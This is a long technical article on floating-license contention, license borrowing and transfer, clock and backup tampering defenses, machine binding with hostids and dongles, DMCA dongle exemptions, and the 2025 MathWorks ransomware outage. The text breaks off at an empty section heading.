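Every borrowed license leaves one fewer for everyone else. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang solved a similar problem for telephone exchanges in 1917, when he worked out the chance that a caller finds every line busy. His result, the Erlang B formula, also gives the chance that an engineer who asks for a floating license is denied one:

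```
                 A^N / N!
B = ------------------------------------
    1 + A + A^2/2! + A^3/3! + ... + A^N/N!
```

Here N is the number of licenses, and A is the average number of copies that would be running if no one were ever turned away. N! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × N. The terms in the denominator are the relative likelihoods that 0, 1, 2, …, N licenses are in use, so B is the share of the time that all N are in use.

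The formula assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that people who are denied a license give up without waiting or trying again. It also assumes a group of users large enough that the request rate doesn't fall noticeably when many of them already have the program open. Session lengths can vary in any way, because only their average affects the result.

A firm with 100 engineers who each use a simulator 10% of the time needs ten copies at once on average, so A is 10. If the engineers share 15 licenses, the formula gives a denial rate of 3.65%, or about one request in 27.

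Now three of the engineers each borrow a license and leave for a customer's site. The remaining 97 want an average of 9.7 copies at a time and share 12 licenses. Their denial rate is 10.8%, or about one request in nine.

Denials roughly triple because the three travelers took 20% of the licenses with them but only 3% of the demand. In the pool, each license served between six and seven engineers. On a laptop it serves one, and if that person still uses the simulator 10% of the time, it sits idle for the other 90%. Each further loan raises the denial rate by more than the one before:

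| Licenses on loan | Licenses left | Engineers left | Requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 100 | 3.65% |
| 1 | 14 | 99 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 13 | 98 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 12 | 97 | 10.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 95 | 19.1% |

The formula assumes a large group, and a hundred engineers isn't quite large enough. The Engset formula, a related one for small groups, gives a denial rate of 3.2% with no licenses on loan and 10.7% with three, so the loans look slightly worse than under the first formula. The assumption that requests arrive at random is less safe, because engineers tend to start work at similar times and someone who is denied will usually try again a few minutes later. The real denial rate is therefore likely to be higher than any of these figures at ten in the morning and much lower at seven in the evening.

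### Limits that administrators set

An administrator can limit the number of loans with a line in the options file. The value in Revenera's *BORROW_LOWWATER* is the number of licenses that must stay behind, which is easy to misread as the number that people may borrow. With ten licenses and a value of 3, users can borrow seven. At the firm with 15 simulator licenses, an administrator who wanted to keep denials under 8% would allow two loans at a time:

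```
BORROW_LOWWATER simulate 13
```

A second setting limits how long each loan can last. The administrator can shorten the vendor's maximum but not extend it, according to Revenera's *MAX_BORROW_HOURS*. Autodesk's *Option File-MAX BORROW HOURS behavior* (2023) gives the example of a customer with five AutoCAD licenses who uses both settings to let people borrow two of them for up to ten days each.

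The length of loans can matter as much as their number, especially when the vendor doesn't allow early return. Suppose ten of the 100 engineers each make one three-day trip a month. If they all borrow for three days, an average of one license is out. If they all borrow for 30 days to be safe, ten are out all the time. The other 90 engineers then share five licenses, and the formula gives a denial rate of more than 50%. The travelers have little reason to choose a shorter loan, since a long one has no downside for them and protects them if the trip overruns.

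Administrators can also decide who may borrow. MathWorks gives the example of a line that lets a user named Fred borrow the Image Processing Toolbox. Adding that line stops everyone else from borrowing the toolbox, even if the administrator only meant to give Fred permission. To bar only one person, the administrator uses EXCLUDE_BORROW instead.

Newer versions of FlexNet offer license transferring, on Windows only, as well as borrowing. The 2026 edition of Revenera's *FlexNet Publisher License Administration Guide* covers both, while the 2023 edition doesn't include transferring. In a webinar, Revenera says transferring moves a number of licenses to an offline site for a set period and still counts their use there. The company recommends it for field tests and remote engineering. The software vendor controls how many licenses move and when they expire.

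### Prepaid license-days

A customer can also avoid taking licenses from the shared pool by buying a balance of license-days from the vendor. According to Flexera's guide, a user going on a five-day trip draws five license-days from this balance and gets a license that works on one named laptop and expires after five days. Until then, the user can run the program as much as they like. The next draw can be for the same machine or a different one.

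The user can't return one of these licenses early or get a refund for unused days. Unused days still come off the customer's balance, but unlike borrowing, this doesn't leave colleagues in the office with fewer licenses. A firm with 300 license-days that sends three engineers away for five days has 285 left, and all 15 of its floating licenses stay in the pool. If an engineer loses a laptop on the first day, the firm loses at most five license-days.

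Paying by the day also gives people a reason to request only the time they need. An engineer who isn't sure when a trip will end can draw five days and draw a few more from the hotel if the trip runs long, since Flexera allows draws during a trip. This requires occasional internet access. An engineer on a ship with no connection has to draw enough days for the whole voyage before leaving, and the firm pays for all of them even if the ship comes back early.

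## Keeping time and license records on a disconnected machine

A license that expires after five days depends on the laptop's clock, and the user can change the clock. Similarly, a license for 100 simulation runs requires the laptop to store the number of runs left, which the user can reset by copying the disk beforehand and restoring the copy later.

License servers have both problems too, because they belong to the customer and are often on networks with no internet access. Vendors use several defenses, which differ mainly in how much they rely on hardware the customer can't alter.

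### Checking for a clock set backward

A program can't learn the true time from an offline computer, but it can look for signs that the clock once showed a later date. According to IBM, FlexNet's license manager does this by checking the timestamps on certain files that the operating system creates. If some of them are later than the clock's current time, someone has probably set the clock back.

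A clock that was ahead by mistake leaves the same traces once someone corrects it. *The System Clock has been set back to the past* (2020), from mapping-software maker Esri, explains that files copied from a computer with a wrong clock can also set off the alarm. Permanent licenses keep working because they have no expiry date to check.

Polar Instruments' *Clock surfing can break your license* describes a customer whose whole department was locked out of its circuit-board design software because a supplier had set up a batch of new PCs with the date one year ahead. A new license doesn't help, because nothing is wrong with the old one. If the clock was only a few days off, the software may start working again once the real date passes the latest date FlexNet found. Otherwise, Polar says, the only solution is often to reformat the disk and reinstall the operating system and all the software.

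A user complained in the forum post *Accidental future date* (2007) that an entire CAD suite was "unusable because of one accidental mouse click." In August 2026, the same error stopped a user of Ansys' student edition, who described it in *Ansys Student 2026 R1* (2026).

Sentinel, a licensing system from the French company Thales, keeps its own record of the time. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* explains that Sentinel's license manager reads the computer's clock once, when it starts, and then measures the time that passes. Changing the clock while the license manager is running therefore has no effect on the license. When the license manager restarts, it compares the computer's clock with the last time it recorded. If the clock is more than 24 hours behind, programs with time-limited licenses stop working. The 24 hours allow for travel between time zones.

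Sentinel unblocks the programs automatically once the computer's clock catches up. A customer who can't wait sends the vendor a file from the blocked machine and gets back a file that resets the recorded time, according to Thales' *Enabling Protected Applications Blocked Due to Time Tampering*. This is much easier than reinstalling everything, but the vendor has to decide whether to believe the customer's explanation.

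These checks can show only that the clock has gone backward, not how long the computer was switched off. If the clock stops during that time, either because of a dead battery or on purpose, the license runs down only while the computer is on. At four hours of use a day, a 30-day license would last 180 days.

### Dongles with their own clock

A dongle with a battery-powered clock solves this problem because it keeps time even when unplugged. Thales sells two such models and says they give more control than the software clock does. When the battery runs out, the dongle no longer works with Sentinel for time-limited licenses, and the customer is locked out. The vendor can prevent this by setting the dongle in advance to switch to the software clock, but this brings back the weaker protection that the vendor bought the dongle to avoid.

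Wibu-Systems, a German company, took a different approach with its licensing system, CodeMeter. The clock in most of its dongles is inside the security chip and has no battery that could fail, but it runs only while the dongle has power, so it can't measure the time the dongle spends unplugged. When the user plugs the dongle in, its clock jumps forward to match the computer's clock if the computer's is later, but it never moves back. For customers who use their licenses rarely and briefly, Wibu-Systems sells a model with a battery.

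A clock that only moves forward also makes honest mistakes hard to undo. If someone plugs a CodeMeter dongle into a computer whose date is a year ahead, the dongle's clock moves forward a year, and any license due to expire in that year stops working, even after someone corrects the computer's clock.

### Signed time from a server

To correct the dongle's clock, the user has to get the time from one of Wibu-Systems' servers. The server signs the current time and sends it to the dongle, which checks the signature and sets its clock, backward if necessary. The software vendor can require a signed time whenever the dongle is powered up, require one no older than a certain number of hours, or let the program start without one.

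A strict setting suits connected machines but causes trouble on disconnected ones. Lambda Research's *License failure system time between computer and CmContainer differs by too much* warns that its software may not start if the computer can't reach a time server. Even without a strict setting, trying to reach the servers can slow a program down. By default, CodeMeter tries four servers for 20 seconds each, so an offline computer may wait 80 seconds. Rockwell Automation's *Change the default CodeMeter configuration* tells users to remove three of the servers and cut the wait for the fourth to one second.

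Wibu-Systems also uses the time servers to disable lost or stolen dongles. When a dongle on its blocklist next requests the time, the server locks it permanently. A dongle that never makes a request stays usable, so this works only if the vendor's program requires regular time updates. Such a program is of little use at a site with no connection.

In principle, someone could carry a signed time to an offline machine on a USB stick. The signature would prove that the current date is no earlier than the one in the message, which is enough to show that a license has expired. It couldn't prove that the date is no later, because a message signed in March still has a valid signature in December. To rule out an old message, the machine has to send the server a random number it has never used before and get it back in the signed reply. This proves that the server signed the time after the machine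 sent the number, but the time will be out of date by however long the reply took to arrive. Over a network this is a fraction of a second, but if someone carries the reply by hand, it may be a day.

### Counters and trusted storage

A vendor can protect a stored record with a counter that can only increase. Every time the machine changes the record, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the record. If someone restores an old copy, the value in it is lower than the counter, so the machine rejects it. The counter has to be somewhere the customer can't reset it, such as the chip in a dongle.

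FlexNet's trusted storage does something similar in software. It is an encrypted file on the customer's machine that only programs built with FlexNet's licensing code can read. It contains fulfillment records, which hold the licenses in much the same form as the lines of a license file. Each record also includes identifiers for the product and the purchase, and the license's expiration date.

Flexera's *Best Practices for Recovering Trusted Storage* (2011) explains how FlexNet protects these records. When FlexNet creates the trusted storage, it records several of the machine's identifiers to tie the storage to that machine. It also writes a sequence number in the storage and in one or more "anchors", which are small pieces of data kept on the machine where they are hard to find or change. Each update increases all of these numbers together.

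Suppose the number is 41 when a customer backs up the storage. The customer then returns a license, which raises the number to 42, and restores the backup to get the license back. The storage now has 41 and the anchors have 42, so FlexNet no longer trusts the record. It marks records that fail this check, or one of two others, with a flag:

| Flag | What FlexNet found | Possible honest cause | Remedy |
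|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | The clock is earlier than the last update | Someone corrected a clock that was ahead | Check the clock, then request a repair |
| HOST | The machine's identifiers have changed | A major hardware upgrade | Request a repair |
| RESTORE | The sequence numbers don't match | Antivirus or disk-encryption software overwrote an anchor | Request a repair |

A program can't check out a license from a record that is no longer trusted. Revenera's *Is there a way to predictively detect inconsistent trusted storage* says that a wrong clock affects only records that expire, so a customer's permanent licenses may keep working after the others stop.

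To request a repair, the customer's machine sends the vendor its current identifiers. The vendor's server compares them with those from the original activation and usually refuses the repair if all of them have changed. An ordinary upgrade of the hardware or operating system can lead to a refusal, and the customer then has to use up a new license. If a machine keeps losing its anchors, Flexera suggests that the vendor consider turning them off for that customer, which also removes the protection against restored backups.

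### Restored backups and copied virtual machines

Anchors work when someone restores only the trusted storage. A backup of the whole disk may include the anchors too, and after a restore FlexNet would then find no mismatch between the two.

One software vendor asked Revenera how to give customers five more days of use when their trusted storage broke, so that a licensing fault wouldn't shut down critical systems. Revenera suggested a short emergency license. If the license has its own anchor, the customer can use it only once and needs a new license after each repair. Without the anchor, a customer could keep reusing it by restoring backups, and Revenera says there is no defense against this.

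Virtual machines make the problem worse. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and its disk and memory are ordinary files, so an administrator can copy it in minutes, with the licenses inside, or take a snapshot and restore it later. Both are routine in data centers.

FlexNet therefore applies stricter rules to virtual machines. It ties trusted storage to the virtual machine's network address, its unique ID and, where available, a "generation ID", which the virtualization software changes when someone copies the machine or restores a snapshot. Flexera calls each of these a "deal breaker", meaning that if any one changes, the licenses are no longer trusted.

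Administrators can also break these rules during ordinary maintenance. FlexSim, which makes factory simulation software, warns customers that restoring a virtual license server from a live snapshot can shut down the vendor daemon. Flexera advises administrators to keep a virtual machine's network address and unique ID the same when they move it, and to save a copy of the ID in case they need to restore it.

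### Activating a license by carried file

At a site without internet access, people carry the messages between the machine and the issuer. With CodeMeter, this works as follows:

1. On the offline machine, the administrator creates a request file. It contains the serial number of the dongle, or of the protected file that takes its place, and lists the vendor's licenses already stored there.
2. Someone takes the file to a computer with internet access and uploads it to the vendor's server, along with a code that proves the purchase.
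3. The server checks that nobody has used the code before and signs a response for that serial number.
4. Someone carries the response back, and the administrator loads it on the offline machine.
5. The machine produces a receipt, which someone uploads to the vendor.

ABB, which sells industrial controllers, treats offline activation as incomplete until the customer uploads the receipt, according to ABB's *Offline activation*. Offline FlexSim customers must exchange a request and response to set up trusted storage before they can request a license. On a connected server, this setup happens automatically.

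The signature doesn't stop anyone from copying the response, so the vendor has to make the copies useless. CodeMeter does this with an update counter for each vendor. If the counter is at 7 when the administrator creates the request, the issuer makes a response that works only at 7. Loading it raises the counter to 8, so the machine rejects the same file if someone loads it again. This matters most when the response adds something, such as 30 more days or 100 more runs, because loading it twice would add it twice. Loading a response that sets a fixed expiry date a second time would just set the same date again.

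| Part of the exchange | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The machine's serial number or fingerprint | Loading the response on another machine |
| The update counter | Loading the response twice |
| The purchase code | Getting responses for two machines from one purchase |
| The issuer's signature | Changing the terms or any of the other fields |

Sentinel's request file contains a fingerprint of the machine instead of a serial number. Thales' *Changes to Workflow* estimates that activation takes less than five minutes offline and less than one minute online, though the offline estimate presumably excludes the time spent going between the two computers.

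### Why returning a license is harder

When an issuer grants a license this way, it doesn't need to trust the customer, because only one machine can load the response, and only once. If someone loses the USB stick, the issuer can safely send the same file again. But when a customer returns a license, the issuer has to be sure that the old copy no longer works. If it took the customer's word, the customer could get a second license and keep using the first.

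The machine therefore has to give up its license before the issuer makes it available again. Thales' *License Revocation by End Users (Client-Side)* describes a tool that disables the license on the customer's machine and then writes a file to confirm it. The customer then can't use the license anywhere until they have uploaded the file and the vendor's server has checked it.

A return can also start with the vendor. Thales' *Canceling Product Licenses* gives the example of a construction firm that rents a design program for a year and wants a refund after three months. The firm first sends a file describing its current license. The vendor replies with a file that cancels the license, and the firm loads it and returns a third file as proof. The vendor pays the refund only after it receives this proof. This takes three files, one more than an activation needs before the customer can start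 work.

Users must carry files even more often to move a license between two offline computers. Rockwell Automation's *Return activations using a data file* describes a four-step process in which users go back and forth between the computers and deliver a receipt in the last step.

The proof of a return is reliable only if the customer can't restore a backup from before it. Otherwise, the customer could make the license work again after the issuer had credited the return. A secure return therefore needs protection against restored backups more than a grant with a fixed expiry date does. That may be why CodeMeter disables returns unless the vendor enables them.

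No procedure can get a proof from a broken computer. If the license was borrowed, the issuer can wait for the loan to end and then needs no proof, since the old copy should have stopped by itself. A permanent license never ends, so the vendor has to either trust the customer or make them buy another.

### Expiry by date and expiry by use

The designer of an expiring license, whether for a simulator or an AI chip, has to choose whether it ends on a date or after a set amount of use. An end date requires a clock that the owner can't set back or stop, while a use limit needs no clock, only a counter that the owner can't reset. CodeMeter and Sentinel support both kinds of limit.

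A date-based license works roughly like a usage license when its clock is weak. If the clock stops whenever the machine is off, it measures only hours of operation. If the software keeps its record of the latest time on the customer's disk, that record also needs protection against restored backups.

Designers of a usage counter have to choose when the program subtracts a unit. If it does so after a run, a user can avoid losing the unit by cutting the power just before the end, but if it does so beforehand, an honest user loses a unit when a run crashes. The memory also has to withstand frequent writing. If a memory cell survives 100,000 changes, a counter that updates the same cell every minute wears it out in 69 days of use, whereas one that updates it every hour takes more than eleven years. Designers can make the memory last longer by spreading the changes over many cells.

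For the issuer, the biggest difference between an expiry date and a usage limit is the revocation delay. An expiry date sets a firm limit on the delay if the clock is sound, but a usage limit doesn't restrict calendar time. A license for 1,000 hours lasts about six weeks on a machine in constant use and 19 years on one used for an hour a week. A customer who expects the issuer to cut them off can also save hours for later.

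| | Expiry by date | Expiry by amount used |
|---|---|---|
| What the hardware needs | A clock that the owner can't set back or stop | A counter that the owner can't reset |
| While the machine is off | The license keeps running down | The license stays as it is |
| How honest users lose out | A wrong clock or a dead battery | Crashes and wasted runs |
| Latest possible end | Known in advance | Unknown |
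| Return under Thales' rules | Allowed until the license expires | Allowed only before the first use |

Thales also refuses returns of licenses that run for a set period, such as 30 days from first use, once the customer has started using them.

A vendor can limit both the hours of use and the expiry date, for example with a license for 1,000 hours that expires at the end of the year. This stops the customer from saving hours indefinitely, but the machine then needs both a reliable clock and a reliable counter.

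## Dongles and other ways of tying a license to a machine or site

An expiry date or a usage limit controls how long a license lasts, but it doesn't stop a customer from loading the same license on ten machines. To prevent that, the vendor must tie the license to something the customer has only one of. FlexNet offers more than a dozen kinds of hostid for this. Some, such as a user name or a computer's name, are only labels the customer assigns. The others vary a lot in how hard they are to copy.

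### From network addresses to security chips

The most common hostid is the Ethernet address of a network card, a 12-digit hexadecimal number. The manufacturer gives each card its own address, but an administrator can usually change the address the computer uses in its settings. In *Securing HOSTID*, a post on the vendor's forum, iqgrande asked whether someone could defeat the lock this way, and the reply acknowledged that they could. Virtual machines make this even easier, because the administrator chooses the address when setting one up. In *using CompositeID for windows and linux env*, a software vendor reports finding that two machines could have the same address.

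A disk serial number is only slightly better. FlexNet reads the short serial number that Windows writes to a disk when formatting it. Copying the whole disk copies the number too, and free tools can change it.

Flexera lists three identifiers that can tie a license to a machine rented from Amazon's cloud. The first is the instance identifier, which Amazon assigns to each virtual machine. A copy of the machine gets a new one. The second is a fixed internet address, which the customer can move between machines, but only one machine can have it at a time. The third identifies the disk image from which a machine starts. It doesn't limit copying, because a customer can start any number of machines from one image.

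A program reads all these identifiers through software on the customer's machine, so a customer who controls that software can supply false ones. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern PCs, can be harder to fake because it holds secret keys that never leave it. Revenera's *Special Host ID Types* describes the company's TPM hostid as an extra layer of security against piracy. This hostid works only on Windows, and only for tying a license server to a machine.

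How much a TPM helps depends on how the program uses it. In *System Identifier Updates in Protection PLUS 5 SDK Version 5.25.4.0*, Dan H. describes a rival licensing product that derives a machine's identifier from the TPM's public key. A public key isn't secret, so if a program only compares identifiers, fake software can supply a recorded one. To benefit from the TPM, the program has to send it a random number and check that the TPM signs that number with its private key. On a virtual machine, the TPM is usually software, which an administrator may be able to copy.

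A good dongle is about as hard to copy as a TPM, since it contains a similar chip. From easiest to hardest to copy, the main identifiers rank as follows:

| Identifier | How a customer could copy it | Honest events that break the license |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Change a setting on another machine | Replacing the card, undocking a laptop |
| Disk serial number | Copy the disk or use a free tool | Replacing or reformatting the disk |
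| Cloud instance identifier | Fake the answer on another machine | Rebuilding the virtual machine |
| TPM | Fake the identifier, or extract the keys if the program demands a signature | Replacing the motherboard, turning the chip off |
| Dongle | Imitate a simple one in software, or extract the keys from a strong one | Losing or breaking it, driver failure |

### When an honest customer's hostid changes

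Flexera warns that a docked laptop uses the dock's Ethernet address and loses it when undocked. A wireless adapter's address disappears when the adapter is off, and VPN software may create a new address every time it starts. Revenera's *Specifying a Server Hostid* describes one of the company's license servers, which avoids some of these problems by storing the address it first selected and reusing it at every launch.

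In *Host ID on HP proliant/ Redhat system*, an administrator with two network cards in a server asked how to keep licenses running if one card failed. Steven E. Protter replied that a card has no moving parts and will almost never fail if it works when new. Another precaution is to combine the two cards into a single connection with one address, which Flexera's 2023 guide accepts as a permanent hostid. But Safe Software's *Hostid.txt file displays "fffffff" as the hostid* says that FLEXlm doesn't officially support combined cards.

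When a hostid changes, the vendor has to sign a new license file, a process Flexera calls rehosting. Until the old file expires, it still works on a machine that has the old network card or imitates its address, so the vendor relies on the customer not to use it there.

Vendors can make copying harder with a composite hostid, which combines several identifiers into a single 12-digit code. Siemens software uses details such as the Ethernet address, disk serial number, computer name and network address, according to Designfusion's *Licensing*. Someone copying the license then has to match all of them.

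But changing any one of them also produces a completely different code. Suppose each of four identifiers has a 95% chance of staying the same for a year, and they change independently. The composite then has a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance of staying the same, so the risk of a broken license rises from 5% with one identifier to 19% with four.

A machine may also have more than one composite hostid. Siemens' *Solid Edge Determining the hostid for Solid Edge licensing* (2024) shows a computer with separate hostids for its wired and Wi-Fi connections. Customers must choose the hostid for the connection that will be active when they run the program. Siemens also tells them to update the tool that reads the hostid, because FlexNet 11.19 significantly changed which values it accepts.

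### How dongles became harder to copy

One of the earliest dongles, from 1980, protected Wordcraft, a word processor for the Commodore PET. It plugged into the computer's cassette port and supplied a fixed pattern of signals that the program checked for. Later dongles for engineering software typically plugged into the parallel port, between the computer and the printer. They let the printer's data through and responded only to a particular sequence from the program. Some also had a small memory where the vendor could store a serial number or a list of features.

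A dongle that always gives the same response offers little protection, because anyone who has one can record the response and write software that plays it back. Dongle makers therefore moved to challenge-response protocols, in which the program sends the dongle a number and the dongle uses a secret key to calculate the answer. If the number is different every time, a recording of old answers is useless.

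The program still has to check whether the dongle's answer is right. If the program contains the same secret key as the dongle, someone can find the key by studying the program. If it contains 1,000 prepared questions and answers, someone can copy the answers and run the program without the dongle. Newer dongles avoid both problems by signing the number with a private key that never leaves the chip. The program checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

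But even this protects only the dongle. Suppose a simulator does the following when it starts:

```
if dongle_signature_is_valid():
    run_simulator()
else:
    exit()
```

Someone can alter the simulator to run without a dongle, leaving the dongle's chip untouched. Changing a single instruction may be enough, and the method works equally well against a parallel-port dongle from 1990 and the newest security chip.

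A strong dongle protects a program better if the program depends on it to run. The vendor can encrypt parts of the program and have the dongle decrypt them when they are needed, so removing the code that checks for the dongle leaves those parts unusable. But someone who has a working dongle can let it decrypt everything, save the decrypted code from the computer's memory, and build a copy that doesn't need the dongle.

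To prevent that, the vendor can move part of the calculation into the dongle, so its code never appears in the computer's memory. An attacker then has to work out what the code does from its inputs and outputs. The main drawback is speed. If each call to the dongle takes ten milliseconds and a simulation makes a million calls, the dongle adds nearly three hours. The vendor can therefore move only steps that the program runs fairly rarely, and if those steps are simple, an attacker may be able to reconstruct them.

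FlexNet treats a dongle as another kind of hostid. Revenera's *Hostid Types* shows that FlexNet uses dongles from outside suppliers, including Aladdin, whose dongle business now belongs to Thales. The license file contains the dongle's number, and the licensing code checks that this dongle is attached. Unless the vendor adds other dongle checks, the rest of the program doesn't need the dongle.

### Moving a license by moving a dongle

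The simplest way to move a FlexNet license between computers is to tie it to a dongle and put a copy of the license file on each computer. The program then runs on whichever computer the dongle is plugged into. But nobody else can use the license while an engineer has the dongle, even if that engineer isn't using the program.

FlexNet's FLOAT_OK keyword solves this by making the license available to the whole network while its dongle is plugged into the license server. Revenera's *FLEXID with FLOAT_OK Example* uses two dongles. A similar file for Acme's layout tool might look like this:

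```
SERVER licsrv1 ANY
VENDOR acmed
FEATURE layout acmed 3.0 permanent uncounted FLOAT_OK HOSTID=FLEXID=9-1a2b3c4d SIGN="7E20..."
FEATURE layout acmed 3.0 permanent uncounted FLOAT_OK HOSTID=FLEXID=9-5e6f7a8b SIGN="C4D9..."
```

The hostid ANY on the first line lets the customer run the license server on any machine, so only the dongles limit the number of licenses. Each dongle on the server allows one person on the network to use the tool, so two dongles give the customer two floating licenses. Nobody can use these licenses on the server itself.

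Suppose an engineer wants to take one of these licenses on a trip:

1. The administrator copies the license line for the first dongle to the engineer's laptop and installs the dongle's driver there. The laptop needs this only once.
2. The engineer moves the dongle from the server to the laptop, which leaves one license on the network.
3. The engineer disconnects the laptop from the network and uses the layout tool on the trip.
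4. After the trip, the engineer plugs the dongle back into the server, and the administrator runs the command `lmreread`. The network then has two licenses again.

If the administrator forgets the last command, the second license stays unavailable even though its dongle is back in place.

A borrowed license expires on a set date, but a permanent license on a dongle works offline until someone takes the dongle away, whatever the laptop's clock says. An engineer on a 45-day sea trial, who would lose a borrowed license after 30 days, can use the dongle for the whole trip. An engineer who comes home early can return the license at once by handing back the dongle, even if the vendor doesn't allow early return of borrowed licenses.

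Borrowing is more flexible in other ways. With dongles, the customer needs a separate dongle and license line for each license that travels, according to Revenera's *Node-Locked to a FlexNet ID Dongle with FLOAT_OK*, whereas a borrower can take any license from the pool. If a laptop with a borrowed license disappears, the license returns to the pool when the loan ends, but a license on a lost dongle doesn't come back. The vendor can't end a permanent license on a dongle without getting the dongle back, so the revocation delay has no limit.

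### Tying a license to a place

Revenera's *Issuing a License that Uses a FLEXid* explains that a vendor can tie a whole license server to a dongle by putting the dongle's number on the SERVER line. In *floating license locked to a dongle?* (2009), a vendor describes a customer who wanted this so that the customer could easily change the server's location. Someone can then move all of a site's floating licenses to another country by carrying the dongle there. TPMs and network cards can also be moved, along with the machines that contain them.

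FlexNet's closest equivalent to a location lock is the INTERNET hostid, which limits a license to a range of internet addresses. According to Flexera's guide, its main purpose is to restrict use by subnet, "implying geographic area." But a subnet can be weak evidence of location. One of the guide's examples is the range 10.10.10.*, and any organization in the world can use addresses beginning with 10 on its internal network.

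A VPN can also give a laptop in another country an address from the office's range. On Windows, FlexNet's tool for reading the hostid then reports the VPN address. Flexera explains how to edit a Windows setting so that the tool reports the physical adapter's address instead.

EDA vendors still limit location by contract, because they sell the right to use a program at one site separately from the right to use it worldwide. Under the online agreement of Synopsys, one of the largest EDA companies, employees may use the software only inside a designated "Use Area." Those who normally work there and live within 50 miles of it may also work from home over a secure network. The customer can pay to extend use to all its facilities worldwide or to those on the same continent as its license server. The customer needs written approval to move the server permanently outside the Use Area.

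Synopsys requires the user of a node-locked license to be physically present at the machine, which rules out logging in from another building.

Siemens defines a site in its EDA terms as a single physical location. Someone who normally works there may occasionally use the software elsewhere, with no limit on distance. Without a wide-area license, the two contracts treat the same engineer differently:

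| Where the engineer uses the software | Synopsys | Siemens |
|---|---|---|
| At home, 30 miles from the site | Allowed over a secure network | Allowed occasionally |
| At home, 60 miles from the site | Not allowed | Allowed occasionally |
| In a hotel on a business trip | Not allowed | Allowed occasionally |

The Siemens rule suits people who travel, but a customer and an auditor could easily disagree about whether working from home three days a week is "occasional."

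Law Insider's *License Types* lists another clause, found in five contracts, that requires customers to keep separate installations of EDA software for licenses that cover different territories. Separate installations make it easier to see whether someone in one territory is using a license meant for another.

The license file can't enforce these limits, so the vendor needs other evidence. Synopsys customers must state in each order where they will use the software. The 50-mile rule depends on where employees live and normally work, which their employer already knows. An auditor could compare these records with the license server's logs, which show who checked out each license and on which machine. But if someone logs in remotely to an office computer, the server may record only that computer. The customer also keeps the logs and the personnel records.

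Some programs contact the vendor directly. Synopsys tells users of its evaluation licenses that its products contact its servers to detect piracy and check that customers comply with their license keys. The connection also reveals an internet address, which usually indicates the country, though a VPN can disguise it. A program at a disconnected site can't make contact.

### Lost, broken and obsolete dongles

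A broken dongle is usually simple to replace, because the customer can send it back and the vendor then knows it is out of use. A lost dongle may still work for whoever finds it, or for a customer who only claims to have lost it. Many vendors therefore treat a lost dongle as a lost license and make the customer buy a new license, so losing a device that costs less than a hundred dollars to make can cost the customer as much as the software.

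A dongle can also become useless without breaking. The operating system needs a driver to communicate with it, and an old driver may stop working after a system update. The customer then depends on the dongle's maker for a new driver, which may have security flaws. An old FLEXlm manual hosted by CSC, a Finnish computing center, lists dongles as an option only for Windows. By 2023, FlexNet also supported USB dongles on Linux and Macs, as well as parallel-port dongles on Windows, although few new computers still had a parallel port.

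US law restricts what customers can do when a dongle fails. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, and some disputes over bypassed dongles have gone to court. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The first round, in 2000, granted only two, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). One covered access controls that had stopped working, including dongles.

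Later rounds narrowed the exemption to dongles. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2006 *Statement of the Librarian of Congress Relating to Section 1201 Rulemaking* required that the dongle be blocking access because of a malfunction or damage, and that it be obsolete, meaning that nobody still made it or that a repair or replacement was no longer reasonably available.

In the next round, Joseph Montoro of Spectrum Software asked for the exemption to also cover dongles that still worked but were incompatible with a newer operating system or newer hardware. The software industry accepted renewing the old exemption but opposed expanding it. The 2010 ruling, available on govinfo, the US government's document site, renewed the exemption without expanding it.

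The Register found no evidence that the exemption had harmed software sales since 2000, and agreed that customers should be able to solve the problem themselves when the market offers no remedy. But she found too little evidence about operating systems, and wasn't convinced that parallel ports were obsolete or would be within three years. The exemption therefore didn't cover a firm whose parallel-port dongle still worked but couldn't be plugged into its new computer.

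Even a firm that met both conditions couldn't legally pay a specialist to bypass the dongle. The exemptions don't apply to the law's separate ban on offering circumvention as a service, so the firm had to do the work itself.

The dongle exemption ended in October 2012. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2012) lists eight new exemptions, none for dongles. At that time, the Office considered every exemption afresh in each round, so supporters had to prove again that people needed it. A firm whose dongle failed in 2013, after the vendor had gone out of business, might still have had a permanent license but no exemption allowing it to bypass the dongle and start the program.

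## Outages and security flaws in licensing systems

A failed dongle usually stops one user. A failed license server can stop a whole department, and a failure at the vendor can stop customers around the world. The people who stop are the ones whose programs depend on the part that failed:

| Where the failure occurs | Who stops working | Who can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer's systems | Anyone who has to sign in, activate a license or renew one | Anyone with a valid license file, loan or dongle |
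| The customer's license server | Everyone using its floating licenses | Users with borrowed or node-locked licenses |
| The network | Users who can no longer reach the server | Users still connected to it, and borrowers |
| The user's machine | Usually one person | Everyone else |

Several of the outages below lasted for days, far longer than most programs' grace periods.

### The ransomware attack on MathWorks

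The best-documented failure at a license issuer is the ransomware attack on MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. Ransomware locks a company's systems so that the attacker can demand payment. About 6,500 colleges and universities use MathWorks products, according to Greig's *MATLAB developer bringing systems back online following ransomware attack*.

MathWorks discovered the attack on Sunday, May 18, 2025. According to the company's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2025), the breach began a month earlier, on April 17, and affected 10,476 people.

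The company's status report, MathWorks' *May 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2025), opened that evening with a notice about "an issue with multiple applications." For the next few days, MathWorks mostly repeated that it was investigating and added more services to the list. It didn't mention ransomware until May 26. Services came back in stages:

| Date | What MathWorks restored |
|---|---|
| May 21 | Single sign-on and multi-factor login |
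| May 23 | MATLAB Online and MATLAB Mobile |
| May 26 | MATLAB Grader, for existing users |
| May 28 | Downloads, and part of the License Center |
| May 29 | MathWorks accounts |
| June 3 | More of the License Center, and part of the online store |
| June 5 | The rest of the License Center |

The License Center, the website where customers activate and manage their licenses, was down for ten days and then only partly working for another eight. From May 28, customers could activate licenses they already owned, but they couldn't yet buy products, renew maintenance or add a license administrator.

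### Who lost MATLAB and who kept it

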